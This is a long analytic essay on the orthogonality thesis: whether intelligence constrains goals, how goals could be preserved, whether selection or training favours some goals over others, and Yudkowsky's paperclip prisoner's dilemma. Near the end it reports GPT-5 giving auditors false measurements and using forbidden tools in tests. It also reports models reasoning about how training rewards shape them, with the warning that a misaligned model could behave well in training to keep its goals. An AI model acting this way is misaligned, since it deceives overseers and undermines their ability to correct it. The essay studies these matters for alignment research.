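One supporting argument is that there are very many possible minds. If a million bits describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ descriptions, and the claim that no mind has some property is false if even one of the minds described has it. Yudkowsky admits that this argument works equally well for any property. It also fails for impossible properties, such as being a program that prints the largest prime number, because there is no largest prime. The argument is more useful for correcting intuition. Bostrom says the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because we compare them with other humans. Among all possible minds they are very similar, with nearly identical brains.

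Armstrong first notes that great scientists have ranged from the humane Darwin to the vindictive Newton, which suggests that intelligence does little to determine a person's ethics. But human minds are a small cluster among possible minds, so these examples can't show how far goals vary outside it.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a mind could learn every fact and still want only pebbles. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might still override them, or a very intelligent mind might never form them. He also considers a machine that pursues a goal without having anything that corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

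Yudkowsky uses a different idea of Hume's, that nobody seems able to get from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without assuming some "ought". The payment argument needs only part of this, namely that a machine can find out how many paperclips a policy yields without deciding whether paperclips are good, just as you can find out whether the sun is shining without first deciding whether sunshine is good. *Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* accepts the argument for an agent's final goal but considers it weak for how the agent pursues that goal. This is partly right, since an agent surrounded by others may have to keep its promises to get any wire, but it would stop keeping them when doing so no longer helped it get wire.

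### Gandhi and the murder pill

A mind that wants only pebbles might keep that goal even if it could rewrite its own code. A goal is reflectively stable if its holder would not choose to replace it when able to do so. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi does not want anyone murdered, and he foresees that he would murder people if he took the pill, so he refuses it.

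The same reasoning applies to the machine that Biko might have built to make heaps of 91. Write $U$ for its present utility function and $V$ for the one the sorters hope it will adopt. It will switch only if

$$E[U \mid \text{switch to } V] > E[U \mid \text{keep } U]$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. Both sides use $U$, because the machine has not changed its goal when it makes the comparison. If it expects to build a million heaps of 91 by staying as it is, and none after rewriting itself to prefer 101, it compares a million with zero. The splendid heaps of 101 that it would build instead do not enter the sum. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces this idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who listed protecting one's goal from change among four sub-goals that almost any efficient goal-directed system would have. Nobody needs to program it in.

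The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes one exception in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to two critics of the thesis. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and reads its code. It threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the same goal. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger AI will make and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites itself to adopt the new goal. Bostrom adds another exception, in which an agent deletes part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

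In both cases the agent uses its old goal to choose the new one. A biologist, Patrik Lindenfors, asked Häggström why the maximizer could not look beyond its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He later admits that this is a bit circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal. The argument also assumes that the agent knows what its goal is. Bostrom suspects that humans let their goals drift partly because they do not know exactly what those goals are, and a messy artificial mind might be in the same position.

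### Agents on paper

The last supporting argument is that mathematicians can already write down agents for any goal. AIXI's formula works with any reward signal it is given. AIXI is not computable, and its computable variants need absurd computing resources. Yudkowsky also describes work on agents that can rewrite themselves while keeping their goals. As of early 2017, these agents' computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If that means $2^{2^n}$ steps for a proposition of $n$ symbols, ten symbols take about $10^{308}$ steps.

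These agents are counterexamples to the claim that every possible mind must come to value sentient life, but they do not show that a practical version would be efficient. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who objects on these grounds must claim that engineers could shrink the formula to a reasonable size for benevolent goals but not for paperclips, and nobody has given a reason to expect that.

Armstrong closes some of the gap with another thought experiment. He imagines an AIXI-like being with unlimited resources trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve a goal $G$. If no efficient machine with that goal is possible, then this designer must fail, and so must a human society that wants to build one and has a million years to try, and evolution on every planet. Armstrong thinks these are extraordinarily strong claims. They are, but he also says they all follow from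 the claim that no such machine is possible, so listing them makes that claim's implications vivid without adding independent evidence against it.

### Does good planning stop at facts?

Häggström was answering Müller and Cannon (2021), whose objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* bears on the second premise. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, from general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth having. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence. But a chess program that considers only the board threatens nobody. To be dangerous, a machine must look beyond its game and notice, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can notice this would not also notice that some things matter more than winning.

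Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. The same people apparently suppose that it could not conclude that stabbing someone hurts and should therefore be avoided, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon consider this line between what it could and could not think arbitrary.

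Häggström replies that the machine could *consider* all of these thoughts but might not accept them, because intelligence also helps a mind reject what is false. A cleverer mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. The machine could similarly reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, and the number of wins is among the things held equal, then the killing has zero utility and the claim is false.

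This gives a fairly good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. A planner has reason to take being switched off into account because it changes the number of wins, whereas the superiority of other goals is relevant only if the machine already measures "better" by something other than wins. But Häggström reads "utility" in terms of the machine's own goal, and he acknowledges that a moral realist would read such words differently.

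Müller and Cannon also point out that a human brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider and stop. Häggström takes this as a sign that humans are confused, and try one purpose after another because they cannot see clearly what they want. That conclusion may be hasty, because a person who gives up counting sand often seems to have learned something. A mind unable to do this could still be better at planning, but it is unclear that it would be more intelligent.

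The dispute is partly about what "intelligence" means. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the word for optimising within a goal, and uses "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. It rejects the view that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data, but it does so partly on the basis of the orthogonality thesis, so it gives someone who doubts the thesis no new reason to believe it. Yudkowsky's reply to people who build good values into the definition of intelligence is that a machine that can surround a star with solar collectors has the same power whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

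The forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* makes the objection without relying on a definition. Its author, a moral realist who gives the thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true, agrees that we can imagine a genius who wants only paperclips. We can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he denies. But this doesn't show that a real superintelligence might deny evolution, because a good general reasoner would find out the truth. A machine able to conquer the Earth would presumably know calculus and know that there are no married bachelors. If it can discover such truths, which are not about physical objects, the author sees no reason why it would miss the truth that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

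The comparison with creationism overlooks the role of failed predictions. A mind that denies evolution will be surprised by fossils and by bacteria that survive antibiotics. The paperclip maximizer need not be surprised by anything, since Yudkowsky allows it to predict with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about right and wrong. Its indifference to suffering doesn't make its predictions worse or reduce the number of paperclips it makes, so it isn't under the pressure that would correct a creationist. One commenter makes a related point about the mathematical examples. Euclid's assumption about parallel lines seemed undeniable for centuries, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. The commenter thinks that morality also has starting assumptions, and that another mind might not share them.

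A realist can reply that moral truths are discoverable even if they never help with prediction. But even if the machine knows that paperclips do not matter, the objection works only if that knowledge leads it to stop making them, and this depends on the third premise.

### Knowing better

Moral internalism is the view that someone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claims that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He doubts that all three are true but concedes that, if they are, most of his case for the paperclip maximizer fails.

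Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a milder view, which would not stop a paperclip maximizer because it says that moral motivation appears only in psychologically normal people or can be outweighed by other motives.

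Dung then argues that even strong internalism would not make us safe. Strong internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers on what people ought to do and feel no inclination to do any of it. They say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, and is perhaps using "ought" to report what other people call right. They can likewise say that a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips does not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but this would not stop it from killing people.

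This reply works if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that moral truth motivates any mind that grasps it. Yudkowsky accepts that the orthogonality thesis contradicts this view, and he counts that against the view. His best evidence is the agents that have been specified on paper, such as AIXI, which chooses whatever maximises its reward no matter what it learns. A defender of the view could say that AIXI never really *grasps* anything. But then a machine could be a superb planner without grasping moral truth, and the fact that moral truth motivates those who do grasp it would give little protection against such a machine.

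### A saucer of mud

Another objection to the third premise is that it misuses the word "want". The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that wanting something involves seeing some good in it. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah* (Lenman 2005) discusses her best-known example, a person who claims to want a saucer of mud but cannot say what would be desirable about having one. Anscombe thought the word "want" had lost its sense in such a case. The philosopher Warren Quinn later described a man who has an urge to turn on radios but does not want to hear anything. Quinn used the example to argue that explaining values as bare desires leaves out evaluation.

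If they are right, a mind that merely steers towards paperclips does not want them, and the conclusion of the payment argument is false as worded. Lenman thinks Anscombe confuses not knowing what someone wants with finding the desire weird. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank, and listeners can tell which because they know what people usually do with fish. People have no usual purpose for saucers of mud, so "I want a saucer of mud" is baffling on its own. But if the man says he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and put it in his hands, everybody knows what he wants, which is why they think he is weird. A desire for as many prime heaps as possible by nightfall is just as clear.

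Lenman's answer to Quinn concedes more. He thinks reasons grow out of rich, stable patterns of many desires. Someone who turns on the radio wants to hear the music, wants the pleasure, and doesn't want to end up joyless and disliked. A creature with a single desire, such as to go on eating plankton, would probably never form the idea of a reason. A strict single-quantity agent might therefore have no reasons, and perhaps only a thin sort of wanting. The pebble sorters have a stronger claim to having reasons, since they argue about heaps, call some of them correct and feel regret. The third premise requires only that the paperclip maximizer's calculations about paperclips drive what it does. It would behave the same way whether we said it "wants" paperclips or "steers towards" them.

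### What counts as a pebble?

The most substantial recent challenge is about keeping a goal while one's picture of the world changes. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, grants that weird minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality. It rejects the assumption that a mind which keeps improving itself would stick to a crude goal. "Paperclip" belongs to the everyday human picture of the world. As the mind works out deeper physics, it has to keep translating between its new concepts and our notion of a bent piece of wire. According to the essay, this translation takes work that a rival valuing intelligence itself does not have to do.

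It can be unclear what counts as a pebble. Two stones frozen together might count as one or two, and a perfect simulation of a pebble might or might not count. For an agent that wants prime heaps, a single doubtful stone can ruin a heap. Every prime above 3 is odd, so the numbers on either side of it are even and cannot be prime. A heap of 13 with one doubtful stone may be a heap of 12, and a heap of 103 with one extra stone is a heap of 104.

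The payment argument does not fully answer this. A paid worker who is unsure about frost-welded stones can ask the customer, but a mind that sorts for the sake of sorting has no customer to ask. It can still avoid most of the problem by making its own pebbles, choosing hard, separate, well-spaced stones that count as pebbles on any reasonable definition and leaving the doubtful ones alone. It would lose a few heaps and need only a small part of its intelligence to do this. The essay claims that others may outcompete a mind burdened with the translation, not that the translation is impossible. Because that claim is about which minds survive, it threatens the strong form more than the weak one.

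Human goals would do no better, because "happiness" and "person" are much harder to define in terms of physics than "pebble" is. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to a related idea, though he cautions that he may not be quoting Christiano correctly. The idea is that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful mind with limited resources, because training can properly check only goals about the mind's own sense data. If so, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and friendly goals might be among those ruled out.

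*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of goals and intelligence on evolutionary grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is surely true of animals. But a merchant who supplies the sorters also learns what the job requires, and soon knows far more about gravel than other people do. Even if learning depends on having *some* goal, this does not show that it depends on having a particular one. According to Dung, an opponent of the separation would have to prove that some specific final goal is a precondition for having or learning certain abilities. He thinks the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because designers can train game-playing systems to maximise almost any score, including scores that lead them to go round in circles. He leaves open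 whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could also come from training on almost any score.

No one has yet met Dung's condition, and the weak form looks very secure. The strong form is probably right about planning, but it is less certain about how a goal holds up as the mind that holds it learns. Neither form estimates how likely such minds are, and *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* warns against inferring that they are likely because they are possible.

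## From possible to likely: which goals evolution and training produce

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds can exist, not how many will. Something can be possible but very rare. For example, of the 78,498 primes below a million, only one, the number 2, is even.

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people who worry about AI tend to conflate claims of different strength. The more defensible claim is that high intelligence can go with almost any motivation, so an AI will not necessarily be friendly. A stronger claim is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, and some language in the field's founding papers makes this sound like a theoretical certainty. According to the post, the stronger claim is plausible but needs a separate argument.

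The orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligent machine *must* have a rich and interesting goal, but not the prediction that it will. So a critic can't use the thesis to show that we should expect something like paperclips instead. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make: someone who thinks nobody will ever build a paperclip maximizer may conclude that such a machine is impossible.

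The argument from the huge number of possible minds comes up again in a discussion on Arbital, the wiki that first carried Yudkowsky's entry on the thesis. One reader, Anton Geraschenko, agreed that it is unreasonable to think all AIs must want the same thing, but pointed out that there are other alternatives to the thesis, such as the view that most AIs will want roughly the same thing. Counting possible minds does not settle whether most will.

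The pebble parable supports only the claim that arbitrary goals are possible. Yudkowsky stipulates that the sorters exist, and the story ends before their machine is switched on, so the machine might still come to value prime heaps by luck. To say which goals are likely, we have to look at the processes that make minds, and the two we know about are evolution and training.

### Values that evolution might repeat

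In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky tries to explain how natural selection, a process that does nothing to spare animals pain, produced creatures that wince when others are hurt. He distinguishes empathy, which is predicting another mind by putting one's own brain into a similar state, from sympathy, which is feeling pleased or pained by the other mind's state. Sympathy may have started between parents and children or between siblings. Our ancestors' relatives mostly wanted things that helped them survive and reproduce, so an animal that took pleasure in its child's pleasure would give useful help in many situations.

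Concern for allies probably evolved next. Vampire bats have a specific habit of giving blood to bats that return the favour, but an animal that feels its friends' pleasures and pains will do them many other kinds of favour and avoid making them angry. Yudkowsky's account relies partly on mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Neuroscientists dispute how much these cells contribute to human sympathy, but caring for kin and trading favours would be useful whatever the mechanism.

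Any species with helpless young and lasting alliances would face similar pressures. Yudkowsky therefore thinks sympathy might exist in a significant fraction of intelligent alien species, though he says only that this is "not impossible". The girl-bird in *Orthogonality* makes a similar guess about love and friendship. Nobody has found such a general use for humour or for nests with a prime number of stones, so these look more like accidents. The evidence for all this is thin, because we know of only one species that has built a technological civilisation.

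Some people expect civilisations to converge on more than this. A reader of *Sympathetic Minds* argued that even aliens without sympathy would need something to stop their society from falling apart, and that humans could trust them to honour a deal even though they might be merciless and exploitative. This is reasonable as an argument about conduct but much weaker as an argument about values, because societies can be held together by different motives. Fear of punishment, religious duty and love of one's neighbours can all do it, and the pebble-sorters presumably keep their society together for the sake of pebbles.

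Even if aliens evolved sympathy, they might not feel it for us. Yudkowsky thinks human sympathy is on by default, but he also says that people need to be able to switch it off for enemies, and often do. If alien sympathy evolved for relatives and allies, it could similarly be switched off for humans, who would be neither.

The forum post *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?* questions whether a feeling creature could have only one fixed want. This is more plausible as a guess that such creatures are rare, since the post does not show that they are impossible. An animal has to eat, avoid injury, find a mate and often raise its young, and separate urges that take turns are a simple way to do all of this. Evolution would therefore rarely produce a creature that cares about strictly one thing. Aliens like the Correct-Nest people, who have one odd passion among many ordinary ones, seem much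 more likely.

This reasoning does not apply to machines. A human predicts other people partly by feeling what they feel, but a programmer can give a machine a model of human behaviour that is separate from the machine's own goals. In *Sympathetic Minds*, a paperclip maximizer treats people as machines with buttons, and smiles at them if that gets it more wire. The girl-bird is also less hopeful about love and friendship in a mechanical creature than in an evolved one.

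### Does competition wear strange goals away?

Machines could still come under selection after people build them. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post, argues that AIs that use all their resources for their own survival will displace an AI that uses some of its resources to make useless paperclips. It compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person may keep the pencil up for a long time, but once it falls it won't stand up again by itself.

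A small overhead can matter a lot over time. Suppose two groups of machines start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, and the other spends a tenth of its surplus on paperclips and grows by 9 per cent. The first group is about 2.5 times as large as the second after a century, and more than 9,000 times as large after a thousand years.

The paperclip makers can avoid this by reinvesting everything now and making paperclips later, so that they grow as fast as their rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a paperclip maximizer could do science and gather computing power "for now", but argues that it must also protect its goal while it revises its own mind, and must keep redefining "paperclip" in terms of its latest physics. Suppose this extra work takes a ten-thousandth of the surplus. Growth falls from 10 to 9.999 per cent,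 and after a thousand years the rivals are only about 1 per cent ahead. The argument depends heavily on how much of the surplus the work really takes, which nobody has measured.

Following the British philosopher Nick Land, the essay also expects competition to eventually favour minds with the drives people call instrumental, such as gathering resources and becoming more capable. Intelligence is useful in every niche, unlike a claw, so the winners should be minds that value intelligence for its own sake. The essay cites human history as evidence, since evolution gave our ancestors a taste for food, status and exploration, and their descendants went on to build the Large Hadron Collider.

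Human history suggests that crude wants can broaden as minds grow more capable. It is weaker evidence that they broaden towards intelligence in particular, since the essay lists monasteries, dead strangers and fictional characters among human passions. Humans also started with many loosely connected wants. A machine with one clear goal would have a reason to prevent that goal from broadening, which humans never had.

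Selection requires rivals, and the essay calls their absence the strongest objection to the selection argument. A machine with a stupid goal might gain a decisive advantage early and then prevent others from competing. The essay replies that such a machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. That is true, but a paperclip maximizer could do all of this to protect its paperclips. Another reader doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. Ants do very well without much of it, and a world where digital copies are easy to make might favour huge numbers of simple agents that mutate quickly.

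Several readers made the more basic objection that the thesis was never about how often different goals arise. They read even its strong form as a claim about what someone with a deep understanding of minds could build on purpose, which doesn't make all goals equally likely to come out of a competition. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's definition, and it means the essay's title overstates what the essay shows. But the essay argues mainly against the expectation that a self-improving machine will keep whatever crude goal it picked up in training, and the thesis does not support that forecast.

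If the essay is right, humans have little reason to feel relieved. Its argument does not imply that an intelligent mind would be friendly, and a mind that wanted only ever more intelligence would itself be close to an agent that cares about a single quantity.

### Oblique minds

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) takes a position between Land's and Yudkowsky's. Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, formulates a Diagonality Thesis on Land's behalf, the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects this claim because a paperclip maximizer seems coherent, but also rejects the strong form of orthogonality. Taylor thinks minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. On this view, some parts of a mind change as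 it gets smarter, but minds do not all end up the same.

One of Taylor's arguments is directly about likelihood. Write $K$ for the length of the shortest program that does a job. Taylor takes the strong form to imply that, for any intelligence and any goal,

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + \text{a constant}$$

But a goal can reuse parts that the mind needs anyway. A mind that thinks with certain mathematical structures can describe a goal about those structures in fewer bits than an unrelated goal. In the standard theory of randomly chosen programs, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so saving 20 bits makes the agent $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as probable. Evolution and AI training do not pick programs at random by length, so this number is only an illustration, but it shows how a goal can be possible and still very unlikely.

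Another argument, from Taylor, is that a mind's values are distorted when it replaces its physics. Similarly, if someone thinks a house has a few rooms connected in one way and then learns that it has more rooms connected differently, any attempt to line up the old plan with the new one will distort something. Taylor suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about mainly at around the human level of intelligence, and adds in the comments that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty the way mathematicians do. A simple mind therefore couldn't have the sorters' goal. For a very advanced mind, only part of the goal is secure, because no discovery in physics will change which numbers are prime, but one might change what counts as a pebble.

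Taylor grants that these arguments are not mathematically rigorous, and readers disagreed about how much they prove. One thought the weak form of orthogonality survives, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be able to end up with any coherent goal that it can state in terms of an accurate picture of the world. Another asked why no general method could translate values from any picture of the world to any other. Taylor answered that this would be easy if each new picture only added detail to the old one, but physics has not developed that way. A mind could choose the translation that distorts its values least, but its choice of how to measure distortion would itself reflect a preference.

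The reader who asked about a general method also thought that aligning AI remains as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of them like ours. Taylor disagreed, arguing that human values would reach a superintelligence only in translation, so people would have less influence over the result. But Taylor does not expect a superintelligence to be kind by default.

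### What training has produced so far

The forum post *Orthogonality is Expensive* argues that keeping a system's goals fully separate from its intelligence takes a lot of resources, so the systems people build will usually be somewhat specialised. Developers train AI systems mostly by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to improve its score. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the only preferences this method makes especially easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended ones.

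Training could produce a preference that nobody intended. Suppose the sorters train a machine on every heap from 2 to 120 pebbles and reward it for accepting the primes. The machine might learn to accept prime heaps, or it might learn to reject every heap that divides evenly by 2, 3, 5 or 7, except heaps of those four sizes. The two rules agree on every heap in the training set, so both earn the same score. They first disagree at 121, which is 11 × 11, and by then the machine may be sorting on its own. A large network trained on many tasks could pick up many such stand-ins, which together would not resemble a single count.

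Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to reduce its influence. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to allow for inconsistent answers. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two means by the combined spread of the two utilities:

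$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then turns $d$ into the probability that the model chooses $x$. If $x$ has a mean of 1, $y$ has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, then $d$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models were more coherent. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

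A paperclip maximizer would also avoid cyclic preferences, so coherence alone is no evidence for or against a single goal. The strength of the models' preferences is more informative. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have almost no preference between a parrot and a law letting AIs own property, unless one of them affected the supply of paperclips. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had stronger preferences across the whole varied set of options, which suggests that they care about many things. But the models had to pick one option each time, and a model's stated preferences may not match what it would do.

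Some of these preferences were surely unintended. The same researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that larger models had more similar utilities, which they suspect is because the models learned from overlapping data. If so, the similarity may not support the sorters' belief that clever minds agree.

People can also order a model to act as if it cares about only one quantity. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements or broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools during tests. The goals in its instructions significantly influenced how it deceived, and the testers' examples of strongly worded goals include "Your only goal is X". This is a reason to be careful with such instructions, but it reveals little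 about what the model wants for its own sake, because the next user can give it a different X.

Two more recent reports bear on whether trained systems would protect their goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that, in transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might earn a reward in training and so make similar actions more likely later. It weighed this when deciding what to do, although the tests did not mention training and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of the model's elaborate efforts to work out what would earn it reward.

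This resembles Gandhi refusing the pill, except that GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. The researchers warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that its argument would be weaker if self-modifying systems naturally protected arbitrary inherited goals. GLM-5.3's behavior is at most weak evidence that they do, since the model was not modifying itself and the goals were hardly arbitrary.

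OpenAI has found similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Sometimes the model avoided an action because training might reinforce it, and sometimes it considered the risk and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training, or for a negative reward. A paperclip maximizer might make the same requests if it expected them to lead to more paperclips, so we can't tell from the requests alone which goal a model is trying to protect.

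## One choice, no trust: human lives against paperclips

Nobody knows how likely a paperclip maximizer is, but if one existed, it might have something humans needed. Whether the two could cooperate without trusting each other is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discovered it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker named it.

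The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, introduces the prisoner's dilemma with a secret trade. A buyer and a dealer agree to leave bags in a forest, one with money and one with goods, and they will never deal with each other again. The buyer does better by leaving an empty bag whatever the dealer does. If the dealer's bag is full, the buyer gets the goods for free, and if it is empty, he keeps his money. The dealer reasons the same way, so both leave empty bags, although both would have preferred the trade.

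Game theorists call leaving a full bag "cooperating" and leaving an empty one "defecting". Defecting dominates cooperating, meaning it gives a player a better result whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only his own choice. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player ranks defecting against a cooperator first, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third, and cooperating with a defector last.

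### Why Yudkowsky changed the story

In Yudkowsky's version of the prison story in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, two accomplices each serve one year if both stay silent. Testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. If both testify, each serves two years. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three.

Yudkowsky thinks this story misleads people because it asks them to pretend that they don't care about the accomplice. Humans have a sense of fairness, honour and sympathy that they cannot switch off when told to. Suppose a prisoner minds each year of his accomplice's sentence $w$ times as much as a year of his own. Testifying takes 1 year off his own sentence but adds 2 years to his accomplice's, which he minds as much as $2w$ years of his own. If $w$ is more than one half, he should therefore stay silent whatever the accomplice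 does. A prisoner like that has no dilemma, so readers who side with him may wrongly think they have solved one.

So Yudkowsky replaced the accomplice with something nobody would feel sorry for. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and only substance S can cure it. Humans can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, and the maximizer wants S to make paperclips. Just before the link between the dimensions collapses, each side gets one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the substance.

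| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

These payoffs are the sentences from the prison example, each subtracted from three. A side that defects always gains one unit and makes the other side lose two. Unlike in the prison example, most readers really do want to defect while the other side cooperates. Yudkowsky chose the payoffs to make people indignant that anyone would weigh billions of lives against a couple of paperclips. That indignation doesn't change the maximizer's choice, and strength of feeling doesn't count in bargaining theory either, because the two sides' utilities have no common unit.

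The economist Robin Hanson replied under the post that the entries in such a table should already include everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. A prisoner who can't bear to betray a friend simply has different payoffs. Hanson added that nearly every textbook gets this right, but students misunderstand it anyway. Yudkowsky agreed about the theory but blamed the example, since people keep thinking of the payoffs as years in prison or dollars until they see a case where the numbers match what they want. Hanson granted that the paperclip example made the point clearer, but he would still start beginners with the prisoners.

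### What the story takes away

Each detail of the story removes a way out of the dilemma. The maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans cannot bribe or threaten it with paperclips in ours. If they could, they might promise it two extra paperclips for cooperating. It would then get 4 paperclips by cooperating and 3 by defecting if humans cooperated, or 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if humans defected. Cooperating would be its dominant choice as long as it believed the promise.

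In Yudkowsky's story, the two sides have never met before and will never meet again, so neither can judge the other by its past conduct or punish it later. In a long series of such meetings, a maximizer might cooperate until humans first defected and then defect for ever. Humans who defected would save an extra billion lives at that meeting but lose a billion at every later one. Hofstadter describes a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played 200 rounds against each opponent. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. But Hofstadter also points out that a buyer who learns that the dealer is dying is strongly tempted to leave an empty bag at their last exchange, even after years of honest trade.

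The maximizer also feels no pain when someone betrays it, which gives readers no reason to sympathize with it. The parable's pebble sorters would be a poor substitute because they seem to feel regret, and some readers would start to care about them.

One reader suggested putting a bomb on each side's pile of S and giving the other side the remote control. This could work, since neither side would gain by seizing more if the other could then blow up its pile. Another reader asked how humans could make a binding agreement with such an alien mind, and a third replied that Yudkowsky had presumably ruled out such agreements by allowing only one meeting.

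### The case for defecting

If the maximizer cooperates, defecting saves 3 billion people instead of 2 billion. If it defects, defecting saves 1 billion instead of none. Let $q$ be the probability that it cooperates. Humans can expect to save $2q$ billion people by cooperating, and by defecting

$$3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$$

billion. The difference is exactly one billion lives for every value of $q$, so humans can choose without knowing anything about the maximizer's mind.

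Many readers in 2008 found this argument decisive. One hoped that Yudkowsky would defect and asked whether anyone could trust him with the future of the human race if he didn't. Yudkowsky had already remarked in the comments, "I didn't say I would defect." The maximizer can reason the same way about paperclips. If both sides defect, humans save 1 billion people and the maximizer gets 1 paperclip. If both cooperate, humans save 2 billion people and the maximizer gets 2 paperclips.

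### Dividing 507 by 13

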